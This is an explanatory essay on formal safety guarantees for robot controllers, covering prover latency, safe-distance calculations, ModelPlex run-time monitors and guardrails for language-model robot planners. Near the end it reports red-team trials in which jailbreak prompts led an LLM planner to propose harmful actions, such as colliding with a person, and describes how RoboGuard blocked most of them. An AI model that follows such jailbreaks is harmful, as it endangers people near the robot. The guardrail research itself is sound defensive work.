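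When an irreversible action has undecided preconditions, the controller finds the quickest set of measurements that would settle them. Reading a serial plate takes 5.7 seconds, and a request to Earth takes 308.5 seconds. If no measurement can settle the preconditions in time, for example because Earth is about to set, the rover holds.

Checking the preconditions only requires looking up a few values, yet it gives the same answer as a proof over every state that fits the rover's knowledge. This is because the preconditions are a list of simple facts, which are all true in every such state exactly when κ already marks each fact as having the required value. The drawback is that the controller can express less. For example, it cannot store "the left or the right path is blocked" and has to mark both as undecided.

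### A theorem for any planner

The controller's main safety theorem is that no irreversible action starts while one of its preconditions is false, whatever the planner proposes and however wrong the inventory record is. The proof is by induction, and its invariant is that the rover's knowledge, κ, is correct about everything it marks as true or false.

The invariant holds at the start because the trusted facts are correct. Measurements preserve it because they return true values. Actions preserve it because they change only the propositions listed among their effects, and the controller updates these from conclusive evidence or marks them as undecided. Some things, such as circuit breakers, can change by themselves, so the controller reads them again just before each action. An irreversible action starts only when κ marks all its preconditions as true, and the invariant implies that they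 are true.

These steps assume that measurements are accurate, that actions have no unlisted effects, and that nothing changes between the last reading and the action. The first assumption was not quite true even in the detailed simulation, where 0.72 per cent of the sensed values were wrong.

In 21,000 simpler trials with accurate measurements, the controller never carried out an irreversible action whose precondition was false, as the theorem requires. A rival rule, which allowed any action unless a precondition was known to be false, did so in roughly 7 per cent of them. Huang and colleagues replayed all 2,033 trials in which the rival rule made this mistake, including some with inaccurate measurements. More than 99 per cent of the mistakes happened because the rule allowed actions whose preconditions had not been settled. In 1,405 trials nothing had established whether the precondition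 was true, and in another 616 a measurement had been inconclusive. A false inventory entry caused the other 12.

The detailed simulation used a real AI model as the planner. Over 58 runs, the model proposed 19 irreversible actions with undecided preconditions, the researchers inserted four more, and the controller withheld all 23.

Demanding proof before every action was equally safe but worked less well. Under that rule the median run took 1.50 times as long as the fastest successful run on the same mission, compared with 1.10 under the mixed rule. Sometimes the rover got stuck. It needed an empty gripper to read a serial plate, but it could not put down what it was holding until it had verified facts it could not check with a full gripper.

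The theorem covers less than the word "safe" might suggest. The rovers dropped things in 10 of 196 attempts to pick up or place an item, and they could not retrieve items from the ground. The theorem does not rule out such drops, because the researchers classified ordinary picking and placing as reversible based on what those actions are meant to do. They also classified driving as reversible, so the theorem does not rule out a collision on the way to a repair either. To use the same rule for obstacle avoidance, a designer would have to treat driving forwards as irreversible and make enough braking distance one of its preconditions.

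### Combining an advance proof with run-time entailment

That change would give a theorem-proving robot a real safety argument. Before the robot runs, the designer proves the following for every state and every command c:

Inv ∧ Guard(c) → [c] Inv

In words, if the invariant and the command's guard are both true, the invariant stays true throughout the cycle in which the robot carries out c. The prover then only has to show in each cycle that Γ ⊨ Guard(c). If it does, and the axioms in Γ are true, then the guard is true and the theorem guarantees that the invariant stays true throughout that cycle.

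For acceleration, the guard is the safe-distance inequality, which required about 41 centimetres in the earlier example. Suppose the sonar is accurate to within 5 centimetres. A reading of 50 means the box is at least 45 centimetres away, so the axioms entail the guard. A reading of 43 means the box could be as close as 38 centimetres, so the axioms don't entail the guard. The robot then brakes, which requires only the invariant, even though it may have had enough room to accelerate safely.

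Arithmetic is enough to check a guard that depends on a single sonar reading. A theorem prover becomes useful when the guard depends on general knowledge. If an operator has said that all glass doors are obstacles and the map shows one 30 centimetres ahead, a prover can use these two facts to prove that the guard is false. The designer still has to be careful about how sensor facts enter the axioms. A camera pointed through the glass might supply "the floor ahead is clear", which contradicts the map, and the prover could then derive both the guard and its negation. Here too, the software should record the measurement and use the rules to derive what follows from it.

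This arrangement answers the objection that a derived action is not a proven safe action by changing what the prover derives. At run time, the prover establishes that the current cycle meets the conditions of a proof made in advance, and that earlier proof supports the claim about all future cycles. LiSA's proof of move(217, 400) would not qualify, because no theorem connects that sentence to the robot's ability to stop.

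If the software sends the braking command whenever the deadline passes without a proof, the theorem covers that cycle too, so a late prover will not cause the robot to hit the box. However, if the prover is late in most cycles, the robot will hardly move.

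## Can a theorem prover answer within a control cycle?

A robot that brakes whenever its prover is late will not hit the box, but it loses speed each time. The earlier robot brakes at 2 metres per second squared and accelerates at 1, so one late cycle cancels the speed gained in two on-time cycles. If a third of its searches run late, it gains no speed overall. How often a prover is late depends on the query, the axioms and the computer.

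### What makes a search slow

The length of a proof does not reliably predict how long a prover takes to find it, because most of the time goes into steps that are not part of the proof. Suppose a prover works backwards from its goal, as LiSA's did, and can choose among three rules at each step. A ten-step proof is then one of 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible sequences. If an operator adds enough rules to give five choices at each step, the number rises to almost 9.8 million. A program that tries a million sequences per second would need up to 0.06 seconds to find the proof in the first case and up to ten seconds to find the same proof in the second.

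Extra axioms slow the search mainly through this branching. A thousand facts about furniture in other rooms may add little time if no rule connects them to the query, but the single earlier axiom that obstacles do not appear suddenly was enough to make a simple search run forever.

Equality adds more choices, because a prover may replace any expression with an equal one. If the axioms allow the terms of a sum to be reordered and regrouped, a sum of five different terms can be written in 1,680 ways, and an unguided prover may derive a new clause for each. LiSA's lowest layer had to add up the pushes from several objects, which helps explain why Amir wanted to attach ordinary code to symbols.

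Arithmetic is awkward for a similar reason. In pure first-order logic, 0.45 and 0.41 are only names, so the prover needs axioms or built-in code to show that one is larger. The difficulty also depends on what the sensors have measured. If they supply numbers for speed and distance, the only unknown in the earlier safety query is the time τ, and the query is a quadratic inequality that a few lines of code can solve. If the axioms only constrain speed and distance indirectly, the prover has to reason about products of unknowns, which is much harder.

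### How Vampire and E search

Vampire and E, two leading provers for first-order logic, work by saturation. They keep deriving clauses until they reach the empty clause or have nothing new to derive. Each keeps one set of clauses that it has already processed and another of clauses that are waiting. In each round, the prover:

1. picks a waiting clause
2. uses it to simplify other clauses, or discards it if it adds nothing
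3. combines it with the processed clauses in every way the inference rules allow
4. puts the results among the waiting clauses.

In the box example, the prover might first pick ¬Do(stop, now) and then the rule that a blocked robot stops. Combining them gives ¬Blocked(now), which is a step in the proof. If the prover next picks the rule about near obstacles, it can combine that rule with ¬Blocked(now), which leads towards the proof. It can also combine it with the rule that a blocked robot stops, which produces the correct but unnecessary clause that a robot near an obstacle stops.

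A prover limits the number of such clauses mainly by deleting redundant ones. Once it has Blocked(now), for instance, it can delete the weaker clause "Blocked(now) or Do(turn, now)". Both provers also order expressions and use equations mainly to replace larger expressions with smaller ones, which stops them from rewriting a sum back and forth.

A search can take milliseconds or hours depending on the choice in step 1. Preferring short clauses often works, but a proof may need a long one. Preferring old clauses ensures that every clause is eventually chosen, though perhaps very late. Since nobody knows the best policy in advance, Vampire runs many strategies, several at once if the computer has enough cores. This raises the chance of finding a proof within a few minutes, but makes it harder to predict when Vampire will find it.

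### How SMT solvers differ

Z3 belongs to a different family, satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers. An SMT solver looks for values that make a set of constraints true. One part handles "and", "or" and "not", and treats a statement such as d > 0.41 as either true or false. Specialised parts then check whether any numbers fit those truth values. If none do, the solver records the conflict and tries another combination.

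To prove that a robot may accelerate, the software adds the negation of the guard to the constraints and searches for a solution. For the earlier sonar reading of 50 centimetres, the constraints are d ≥ 0.45 and d ≤ 0.55, and the negated guard is d ≤ 0.41. No number satisfies all three, so the guard follows. For the reading of 43 centimetres, the solver can return d = 0.40 as a counterexample. This shows that the guard does not follow from the reading, so the robot can brake at once without waiting for a deadline.

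The solver always finishes on constraints like these, but it may not when the problem includes rules that begin with "for all". It has to choose which objects to apply those rules to, usually by matching them against names that already occur in the problem. Given GlassDoor(door7) and the rule that all glass doors are obstacles, it would conclude that door7 is an obstacle. This works well when the useful objects are already named, but for some problems the solver keeps generating new instances of the rules or returns "unknown".

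### What the competitions measure

The CADE ATP System Competition (CASC) compares automatic provers every year. The table shows some of the 2025 results published by TPTP, the project whose library supplies most of the competition's problems. Each time is the average over the problems that prover solved.

| Problems | Vampire 5.0 | Another prover |
|---|---|---|
| First-order theorems | 455 of 500, 6.6 s | E: 364 of 500, 19.2 s |
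| First-order theorems with arithmetic | 131 of 150, 4.4 s | cvc5: 108 of 150, 16.4 s |
| Typed first-order problems where no proof exists | 110 of 150, 1.3 s | iProver: 86 of 150, 23.0 s |

These are impressive results on difficult problems. Vampire won every division again in July 2026, according to TU Wien Informatics' *World Champions in Trustworthy Software & AI* (2026), an announcement from the university that leads Vampire's development. Connect++, which works backwards from the goal somewhat like LiSA's PTTP, fared much worse in 2025. It solved 102 of the 500 first-order theorems and took 67 seconds on average.

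In the 2026 contest, provers have a time limit of at least 120 seconds per problem on eight-core processors (Sutcliffe, 2026, *Proceedings of the 13th IJCAR ATP System Competition (CASC-J13)*). The organisers rank provers by the number of problems they solve and use average time only to break ties. They also leave out problems that most provers can solve, which are probably the ones that most resemble a robot's queries. A failure rate of 9 per cent in the competition is therefore weak evidence of how often a robot's prover would fail.

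The averages are no better as a guide to deadlines. On 50 problems about real numbers, the older Vampire 4.9 solved 36 in an average of 0.58 seconds, and Vampire 5.0 solved 37 in an average of 1.53 seconds. A single extra proof that took about 36 seconds would account for the difference. Sutcliffe notes that provers solve most problems quickly and very few slowly. A mathematician can wait for the slow ones, but a robot that makes 20 decisions a second would face about seven slow searches every hour even if only one search in 10,000 were slow.

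The annual contest for SMT solvers, SMT-COMP, gives each solver up to 20 minutes per problem, and even its ranking for quick answers allows 24 seconds. Its results vary enormously with the kind of logic:

- In SMT-COMP's *Equality (Single Query Track)* (2025), which covers problems with quantifiers and equality, the winner, cvc5, solved 1,714 of 4,426, or 39 per cent.
- In SMT-COMP's *AUFNIRA (Single Query Track)* (2025), where quantifiers occur together with products of unknown numbers, cvc5 solved 53 of 300, or 18 per cent.
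- In SMT-COMP's *FP (Single Query Track)* (2025), about floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of bits, a solver called Bitwuzla solved 1,263 of 1,334, or 95 per cent.

The problem sets differ in difficulty, so the percentages don't isolate the effect of the logic. They do suggest that a designer should find out what kind of problem the robot's queries are before choosing a solver. The designer would then have to time those queries on the robot's processor, including queries that arise after an operator adds axioms, and look at the slowest.

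### An eight-step proof that took 3.7 seconds

TPTP (2026) publishes the log of a 2026 competition run on a problem similar to one a well-informed office robot might pose. The problem has about 8,000 axioms in the vocabulary of Cyc, a large collection of commonsense knowledge, and the prover has to show that a particular thing is not a subclass of another. The proof uses the rule that anything with a superclass is a collection. The thing in question is an "application context", and a chain of five rules shows that every application context is an individual. Nothing is both an individual and a collection, so the thing has no superclass.

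The proof uses eight axioms and eight inference steps, twice as many steps as the box example. Vampire took 3.681 seconds to find it on seven cores, and by then it had numbered more than 32,000 formulas and clauses. The competition measured 4.8 seconds, which also includes starting the program and printing the proof.

More than two dozen other strategies started and stopped before the successful one finished. Some had discarded most of the axioms as irrelevant, and the quickest of these ran out of things to derive after nine milliseconds without finding a proof. A prover can evidently derive everything it can from a small set of axioms within a 20-millisecond control cycle, once it has read them in. The difficulty is choosing a small set that contains the eight axioms the proof needs.

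A robot may also have a slower computer. The Perseverance rover, which has driven autonomously on Mars, uses a 133-megahertz processor, according to Chandler and colleagues. Vampire's successful strategy executed 4.42 billion instructions, which would take the rover's processor 33 seconds at one instruction per clock tick.

### Turning delay into distance

Mitsch and colleagues' safe-distance formula shows how such delays would affect the clear distance a robot needs and the speed it can safely hold. The table takes ε, the longest time between control decisions, to be the time the robot has to wait for its prover. It uses the earlier robot, travelling at 1 metre per second. The third column sets the acceleration to zero, for a robot that only keeps its speed. The last column gives the highest speed that a robot could safely hold with 1 metre of clear floor ahead.

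| Time between decisions | Distance needed to accelerate | Distance needed to hold speed | Top speed with 1 m clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 s | 0.28 m | 0.27 m | 1.96 m/s |
| 0.1 s | 0.41 m | 0.35 m | 1.81 m/s |
| 1 s | 2.5 m | 1.25 m | 0.83 m/s |
| 5 s | 26.5 m | 5.25 m | 0.20 m/s |

Waiting 100 milliseconds for an answer instead of 20 requires little extra space, so a designer has some freedom within that range. But a robot that accelerates for five seconds covers 17.5 metres, reaches 6 metres per second and needs another 9 metres to stop. An office is unlikely to have that much free floor, so the robot would have to stop accelerating between answers or move at only 20 centimetres per second. At constant speed, it would need 3.93 metres to wait 3.681 seconds for Vampire's eight-step proof. PanelShield (2026) has a total latency of 4.1 seconds, which would require 4.35 metres at the same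 speed.

These figures are too optimistic if the search takes up the whole cycle, because the formula assumes that the controller reads its sensors and issues a command at the same moment. A prover that searches for a second bases its command on a reading that is already a second old, and the robot follows that command for another second until the next answer arrives. At a constant 1 metre per second, the reading must therefore show at least 2.25 metres of free floor instead of 1.25. The software can avoid most of this extra distance by testing the safe-distance inequality against a fresh reading just before it sends the command, since that test takes almost no time.

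### Deadlines and fallbacks

A deadline prevents slow searches from increasing ε. If the software starts braking whenever 0.1 seconds pass without a proof, the robot needs about 41 centimetres to accelerate, even if some searches would have taken an hour. Setting a deadline is the strongest answer to concerns about worst-case proof times, and it works with any prover.

The timer must work independently of the prover, though. Vampire's successful strategy used 202 megabytes of memory, and the other strategies were competing for the same cores. If a search like that can delay the code meant to stop it, ε is no longer 0.1 seconds. An engineer would want the braking code on a separate processor, or at least under an operating system that guarantees it time to run.

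The right deadline depends on what the robot is doing. Randell's five-second deadline was meant for planning routes, so a designer can give slow questions such as route planning to one prover and check the stopping distance with a quick test.

### Asking easier questions

Grosskreutz wanted high-level controllers to attempt only simple deductions. One way to keep deductions simple when there are many axioms is to give the prover only the axioms that look relevant, as many of Vampire's strategies do. In ordinary first-order logic, this is safe for a robot that acts only on proofs, because leaving out a true axiom can make the prover miss a proof but can't make a false conclusion provable.

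Leaving out facts can be unsafe when the software uses default reasoning. If it omits Object(C) as irrelevant and then assumes that the only objects are those on its list, it may conclude that the path is clear when C is in the way. A designer who relies on circumscription or negation as failure has to show that the selection of facts never leaves out an obstacle.

A designer can also restrict the language to a decidable fragment. One such fragment, called "effectively propositional", has names for objects but no functions that generate new ones, and it restricts how quantifiers may nest. The four box axioms belong to this fragment, but the rule that obstacles don't appear suddenly doesn't, because next(t) generates infinitely many later times.

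In this fragment, the prover could replace each rule with all its instances, leaving finitely many statements that are each true or false. With 20 names, a rule with three variables has 8,000 instances and a rule with five has 3.2 million. In TPTP's 2025 results, Vampire solved 186 of 200 problems of this kind, taking an average of 9.3 seconds each, and ran out of time on the other 14.

The designer needs both a guarantee that the search will end and a limit on the number of steps it takes for the largest problem that can arise. Such a limit is possible if the designer also caps the number of objects and variables. For example, the software could track at most 50 obstacles and brake if the robot's sensors detect more.

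### Reusing the last proof

Most of a robot's axioms stay the same from one cycle to the next. If the sonar reading changes from 50 to 49 centimetres, a new search would probably end in the same proof with one number replaced. The competitions give each prover one unfamiliar problem at a time, so their results don't reflect the time a prover could save by reusing its previous proof.

The software could store the last proof and test whether its axioms still hold. If they do, the conclusion still follows whatever else has changed, because in first-order logic adding facts never invalidates a proof. The proof of Do(stop, now) uses two facts about the box, so moving a chair does not affect it. Checking a stored proof takes time roughly proportional to its length, and this proof has four steps.

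The saving disappears when something important changes. If a person steps out of a doorway, the old proof may no longer apply, and the prover then has to start a longer search just when a quick answer matters most. The prover would look fast to an engineer who measured only the average, but its worst case is as bad as before, so the robot still needs a fallback.

With defaults, the software must also check that no new fact, such as a newly detected object, withdraws an assumption behind the stored proof.

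### Compiling the rules into hardware

The situated-automata approach and Poole's suggestion of compiling rules into circuits avoid the search. For a robot with 16 sonars, a circuit could compare all 16 readings with the safe distance at once and combine the results in a few gates. The delay is the time the signals take to pass through the circuit. It doesn't depend on the readings, and an engineer can calculate it in advance. SafeTap's lookup table is a software version of the same idea.

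A circuit is less flexible than a theorem prover. It has a fixed number of inputs, so "for all obstacles" becomes "for all 16 sonar readings", and a new kind of rule requires a new circuit.

A circuit may be the right choice for collision avoidance, because a robot needs little commonsense knowledge to calculate a braking distance. Deliveries may require much more, for example to work out why nobody has answered the door, so a circuit may be the wrong choice for them.

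### A model checker on the robot

The best recent example of formal reasoning at driving speed uses model checking instead of a first-order prover. Chandler and colleagues describe an earlier system that planned how a simulated car should overtake in heavy traffic. It sent the traffic state to SPIN, a standard model checker, which returned a safe path. Checking the model took about 20 milliseconds, but compiling it and passing messages between the programs brought the total delay to about 3 seconds. A car at 30 metres per second travels 60 centimetres in 20 milliseconds and 90 metres in 3 seconds.

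The same danger applies to even a very fast theorem prover. LiSA's layers exchanged axioms over a network protocol, and a program that starts a new copy of Vampire for each query would have to load the axioms every time. A fair measurement of response time has to run from the sensor reading to the motor command.

Chandler and colleagues removed the delay of compiling a model for each plan by writing a small model-checking algorithm directly into the robot's code. They also kept the problem small by having the robot make a temporary model of its immediate surroundings that includes only the obstacles that interrupt its normal behaviour of driving straight ahead. The algorithm then searches sequences of simple manoeuvres.

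The search resembles a proof by contradiction. The software gives the checker the claim that no acceptable sequence of manoeuvres exists. If the claim is false, the checker returns a counterexample, which serves as the plan. Even on a low-powered computer, this method let the robot escape a cul-de-sac, where a purely reactive robot can get stuck.

A temporary model with few states limits the search, which an open-ended set of first-order axioms doesn't do. But the robot can't accept a new general rule the way LiSA could. Chandler and colleagues assume that the surroundings are static while the robot plans, that its movements are accurate to within a tolerance and that errors in its laser range readings have a known limit. They give informal proofs of two basic properties of their method. Their robot shows that planning by exhaustive search can be fast enough for local obstacle avoidance,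 but its speed comes from the small model, so it isn't evidence that a first-order prover with thousands of axioms would answer in time.

### Language models and proof search

Language models can now write proofs that a program checks step by step. This is useful at design time, because an engineer can wait for a proof and the checker rejects any mistakes in it. A model might suggest the invariant that Mitsch and colleagues had to find by hand, or turn a written safety rule into a formula. Ferrando (2025), in *Watchdogs and Oracles*, considers language models very good at translating ordinary language into formal specifications, but warns that they make errors and offer no formal guarantees. A checker can't detect whether a formula says what the engineer intended, so a person still has to read it.

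Like any other prover, a large language model can't guarantee an answer within a control cycle, and it is usually slower to start. It may need seconds to write a proof, and if the checker rejects that attempt, there is no way to predict how many more it will need. A robot could instead use one to plan while parked, or to propose commands for a fast monitor to check.

Proof search already uses smaller learned models. The strategy that found the eight-step proof in the 2026 competition used a trained neural network to help choose which clause to process next. If the network chooses badly, Vampire may take longer or run out of time, but the inference rules still prevent it from proving anything that doesn't follow from the axioms.

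## What a proof about the controller leaves out in an open environment

A robot can hit a box even if its prover never makes a mistake, meets every deadline and proves the right property, namely that the next command preserves the invariant. The proof is about a model that contains values for the distance to the box and the strength of the brakes, and it cannot establish that either value is right.

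Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, state exactly what is missing. Write ρ(α*) for the changes of state that the model allows and ρ(γ) for those that the real robot and its surroundings can produce. A safety proof about the model carries over to reality if

ρ(γ) ⊆ ρ(α*)

The inclusion means that nothing happens in reality that could not happen in the model. Engineers can prove theorems about α* because somebody wrote it down, but nobody has a complete description of γ, so they can gather evidence for the inclusion but cannot prove it. This limit applies whether the proof about α* was finished last year or by the robot a millisecond ago. The inclusion is hardest to believe in an open environment, where the modeler could not list every object, event and person in advance.

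One response is to change what the symbols mean. In the panel discussion by Shapiro and colleagues, Amir says that connecting a symbol to a sensor gives it a practical meaning, so that an obstacle is exactly what the robot's reasoning system takes it to be. Obstacle(box) is then true whenever the sonar software classifies the box as an obstacle. But this means the theorem shows only that the robot will not hit anything its software has registered, and a pedestrian would want a guarantee about solid objects, whether or not the software has registered them.

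Soutchanski says in the same discussion that terms for sensor data get their meaning from the real world while the robot runs. If so, the theorem is about real boxes, and the sensor facts can be false. The link between a symbol and the thing it stands for is called grounding. Randell points out that in a simulation the programmer stipulates this link, so a simulated test can easily miss grounding errors.

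### From the box to the collision

The earlier robot is moving at 1 metre per second and may accelerate when the nearest box is more than 41 centimetres away. Its prover derives that condition from the axioms, and the software sends the command to accelerate. Every step of the proof is valid, but something can go wrong at each stage from sensing the box to moving the robot.

The sonars may miss the box. Amir's remedy for unreliable sonars is to compare each one with its neighbours, which helps when one of them gives a strange reading. It doesn't help if a smooth, slanted panel deflects the sound away from all of them, because their readings then agree but are all wrong. Proofs that allow for sensor uncertainty assume a limit on the error, and a margin of 5 centimetres doesn't cover a box that the sonars fail to detect.

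Amir notes that sensors make reasoning somewhat easier, because the sentences that software makes from their readings typically contain no "or". Leaving out the "or" can also hide uncertainty from the prover. A faint echo might come from a box or might be noise, but the software either adds Near(box, now) or adds nothing.

Rounding causes a similar problem. Suppose the software records obstacles on a map of 25-centimetre squares and measures the distance to the middle of each square. A box recorded at 50 centimetres may really be 37.5 centimetres away. The robot accelerates for one cycle, brakes fully from the next and hits the box at about 0.36 metres per second. Because the size of the rounding error is known, the designer can fix this by subtracting 12.5 centimetres from every distance, but no such correction exists for a missed box.

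At the top of a staircase, the sonar correctly detects no obstacle ahead. If the axioms don't cover drops, the prover derives that the robot may go forward, and the robot falls down the stairs. The fall doesn't violate the safety property "never drive into an obstacle", so that property omits the hazard too.

**Other agents.** Soutchanski stresses that people and devices act independently of the robot. The robot cannot observe all of their actions and learns about the effects only through its sensors. The "box" may be a trolley that somebody starts pushing towards the robot at 1 metre per second, just after the sonar has correctly measured 50 centimetres. The robot accelerates for one cycle and then brakes, but it is still moving at about 0.8 metres per second when it hits the trolley a quarter of a second later.

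A fact stored in the robot's memory can also become false. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (2026), by Barak Or, founder of a company called STATE16, gives the hypothetical example of a warehouse robot that travels at 1.2 metres per second and needs 95 centimetres to stop, including a safety margin. Something blocks its view, so it can rely on only 80 centimetres of clear floor, but an out-of-date map still shows a clear aisle and the planner proposes a shortcut. A filter for harmful instructions allows "move to the target pallet", the low-level controller accepts the command because it treats the map as correct, and nothing in this sequence checks whether the map is still reliable.

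The 41-centimetre rule assumes that the robot can brake at 2 metres per second squared. If worn brakes slow it at only 1.5, a robot that correctly derives permission to accelerate 42 centimetres from the box will hit it at about half a metre per second, even if the sonar is accurate and the box stays still. The collision happens because the axiom about the brakes is false.

### Building a monitor from a proof

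The robot can detect worn brakes by comparing its actual motion with the model's prediction. ModelPlex can build monitors that make this comparison. It also produces the checks described earlier, which screen an untrusted controller's commands before they reach the motors.

Mitsch and Platzer explain the method with a water tank that holds x litres and has a maximum of m. A controller runs at least once every ε seconds. Each time, it chooses a flow f of at most 1 litre per second outwards or (m − x)/ε litres per second inwards. Mitsch and Platzer prove in advance that the tank cannot overflow, because the controller can add no more than m − x litres before it runs again.

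The monitor has to decide whether two successive measurements fit the model. Let x be the first measured level, x⁺ the next one, f⁺ the flow between them and t⁺ the time that has passed. The software asks the prover KeYmaera X to prove that some run of the model leads from the first measurement to the second:

⟨α*⟩ (x = x⁺ ∧ f = f⁺ ∧ t = t⁺)

The proof cannot succeed for every possible pair of measurements, because no run of the model fills an empty tank instantly. But the prover can do much of the work before it gets stuck. It reduces the loop to a single cycle, solves the equation for the water level and eliminates the quantifiers. This leaves some arithmetic that it cannot settle without the measurements:

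−1 ≤ f⁺ ≤ (m − x)/ε ∧ x⁺ = x + f⁺t⁺ ∧ 0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ ε ∧ x ≥ 0 ∧ x⁺ ≥ 0

The monitor is a formula made up of these leftover conditions. It requires that the flow is permitted, that the new level matches that flow, and that the controller ran on time. In each cycle, the software substitutes the measured values into the formula and evaluates it, which takes time proportional to the formula's length.

This is a modest form of run-time proof, in which checking the measurements completes, for the current run, steps that the advance proof leaves open. If the system started in a permitted state and every pair of measurements since then has passed the check, Mitsch and Platzer's theorem guarantees that the latest measured state is safe.

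An exact monitor would raise many false alarms because real clocks drift and real valves are imprecise. Designers can build the expected errors into the model so that only larger deviations trigger the fallback.

### Why the warning may come too late

When a robot brakes from 1 metre per second, the model predicts a speed of 0.8 metres per second after a tenth of a second. With the worn brakes, the speed is 0.85, so the monitor detects a mismatch. The fail-safe action is to brake, but the robot is already braking with the same worn brakes.

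The robot stops with less than 2 centimetres to spare if it started braking 35 centimetres from the box, but it hits the box if it started at 30 centimetres, which is enough according to the theorem. The warning is more useful for the next approach, because the software can assume weaker brakes and keep a longer distance.

Mitsch and Platzer acknowledge that a deviation may already have made the system unsafe by the time this kind of monitor detects it. A simpler monitor that waits for the tank to overflow is also too late, and one that waits for the invariant to fail may be, because the proof does not cover what the controller can do once the invariant has failed.

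Their solution is a prediction monitor. Before the system carries out a command, the monitor checks that the invariant will hold until the next cycle under every deviation up to a chosen limit. Allowing for any braking power between 1.5 and 2 would cover the worn brakes, just as allowing for half-power brakes covered the wet floor.

A safety proof can make the weaker assumption that the model's errors are limited, instead of assuming that the model is exact. Mitsch and Platzer say that a guarantee is impossible without some such limit. A snapped brake cable would exceed any practical limit, because a robot that allowed for having no brakes could never drive towards a wall.

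A box that the robot has missed is harder for the monitor to detect than a worn brake. The model allows the robot to drive along an empty corridor, so the robot's speed and position fit the model until it hits the box.

### How often simulated cars fitted their model

Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018), in *VeriPhy*, extended this approach from the model to the executable program and evaluated it on commodity robot hardware. Safety then depends on whether the physical surroundings behave as modeled, and verified monitors check this at run time.

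Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots*, measured how often this was true of simulated cars. Their model describes a car that follows lines and circular arcs from one waypoint to the next. The car is safe if it stays within a set distance of the path (1 metre in the tests) and obeys the speed limits at the waypoints. The table shows how often the check on the car's physical motion failed for one of the automatic controllers and for amateur human drivers.

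| Track | Automatic controller | Human driver |
|---|---|---|
| Tight turns | 4.0% at 4.0 m/s | 21.1% at 9.7 m/s |
| Medium turns | 8.2% at 6.3 m/s | 41.3% at 9.9 m/s |
| Wide, fast curves | 66% at 29.5 m/s | 48% at 28.9 m/s |

There were no safety violations, although another controller could not complete the fast track. Most of the failed checks were therefore not near misses. The simulator's physics was more complicated than the model's, and the difference mattered more at high speed.

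But on the fast track, the proof did not apply to about two-thirds of the automatic controller's checks. The evidence that the car was safe at those moments is that nothing went wrong in the simulation, and a proof was supposed to provide better evidence than that. The car brakes when a check fails, but Bohrer and colleagues say that this braking does not have the usual strong guarantee without further assumptions. They also assume perfect sensing and leave it to a separate planner to choose waypoints that keep the car away from obstacles.

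### Rules written by a language model

ModelPlex can check only the quantities that its model contains, so it cannot detect that the model should have included stairs. A designer could try to list more hazards, but whether something is a hazard often depends on the situation. A robot should normally avoid a construction site, for instance, unless it is there to rescue somebody.

RoboGuard, the system presented in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025), checks plans made by a large language model. It uses a second language model to work out what general rules mean in a particular place. In tests, the designer supplied three rules: respect privacy, do not physically harm anyone, and stay away from hazardous areas. SafeTap's designers, by contrast, had to write their formal rules by hand before the robot ran.

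While the robot works, its software maintains a map of regions and objects. RoboGuard gives this map and the general rules to a trusted language model, which reasons about each rule and writes a formula in temporal logic, a formal language that includes "always" (□) and "eventually" (◇). For a map that contains a person, it might write:

□ ¬goto(person)

This means the robot must never go to the person. Ordinary software then checks the proposed plan against the formulas and blocks the plan if it violates one. The trusted model does not receive the user's instructions, so a malicious user cannot easily get it to write weaker rules.

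Ravichandran and colleagues tested RoboGuard with seven kinds of harmful behaviour, such as colliding with a person or blocking an emergency exit. They wrote ten versions of the request for each behaviour and tried all 70 in three kinds of simulated environment, giving 210 trials for each method of attack. Prompts designed to get around the planner's own refusals produced harmful behaviour in 92.3 per cent of trials without RoboGuard and 2.3 per cent with it. When the attackers could see RoboGuard's internal state and adapt to it, they succeeded in 5.2 per cent of trials. RoboGuard did not block any of the safe tasks.

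On a real wheeled robot, the same kind of attack succeeded with all 35 harmful requests when RoboGuard was off and with none when it was on. However, 35 trials are too few to rule out a failure rate of up to about 8 per cent.

The paper states that RoboGuard is guaranteed to provide a safe plan whatever the planner proposes, where "safe" means that the plan satisfies the formulas the trusted model wrote. The remaining failures are compatible with this guarantee because the formulas can be wrong. When the researchers stopped the trusted model from reasoning step by step before it wrote the formulas, successful attacks in the office-building simulations rose from 4.3 to 12.8 per cent. They attribute the increase to worse formulas, since the software that enforces them had not changed.

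One of their own examples contains such a mismatch. The trusted model reasons that the robot should not block a doorway and must leave immediately if it goes there. It then writes:

□ (goto(doorway) → ◇ ¬goto(doorway))

This requires the robot to leave eventually. A robot that stood in the doorway for an hour and then left would satisfy the formula.

RoboGuard also depends on the map. In one test, somebody told the real robot to find a person and collide with them. No person was on the map at first, so RoboGuard had no rule about one and let the robot explore. When the mapping software added a person, the trusted model wrote a new rule and RoboGuard blocked the next plan.

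This is a good example of what run-time reasoning can do with a new fact, but it also means that there is no rule for a person the mapping software misses. Ravichandran and colleagues list the need for an accurate, up-to-date map as a limitation.

### A certificate that depends on the map

A correct map and a correct formula may not be enough to establish safety. Suppose a robot must never enter a construction area, and its plan is the single action goto(hall). A monitor accepts the plan because it does not mention the construction area, but the shortest route to the hall may go through that area.

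*GARV* (Das, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in tests that combined RoboGuard with SPINE, the planner RoboGuard's developers had used. RoboGuard wrote the correct rule about the construction area in all 14 test cases, but it accepted two plans whose routes went through that area. Another five cases ended in errors because the planner wrote its "inspect" actions in a format the checking software did not support. Das and colleagues designed the maps to expose such problems, so these numbers do not measure how often such problems would occur in an ordinary building.

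The GARV system expands each action into the movements it could cause. The designer supplies an "action contract" that describes the routes the navigation software may take, and GARV checks them against the rule. If two routes are equally short and only one is safe, GARV withholds its certificate, because the robot might take the unsafe one. If the navigation software can be made to follow a particular route, GARV can also look for a safe one.

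In 28 cases with hand-written rules, expanding the actions exposed all 12 hidden hazards and gave the expected answer in the other 16 cases. Checking all permitted routes on simulated maps with 100 regions took a median of about 2 milliseconds, even when GARV allowed detours of up to four extra steps. A robot could easily repeat the check whenever its map changes.

Das and colleagues call the result a "model-relative certificate". Their theorem assumes that the action contract includes everything the navigation software could do and that the monitor recognises every violation of the rule. They say a missing connection on the map, an outdated map or an undocumented effect of an action can invalidate the certificate. The lunar rover's theorem similarly assumed that actions had no unlisted effects. GARV's tests used fixed maps and did not model perception errors or physical motion.

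This wording is more informative than "proved safe" because an engineer can learn from it what to check. For example, a closed fire door might change the route, so the engineer knows to check whether the map and the contract cover that case.

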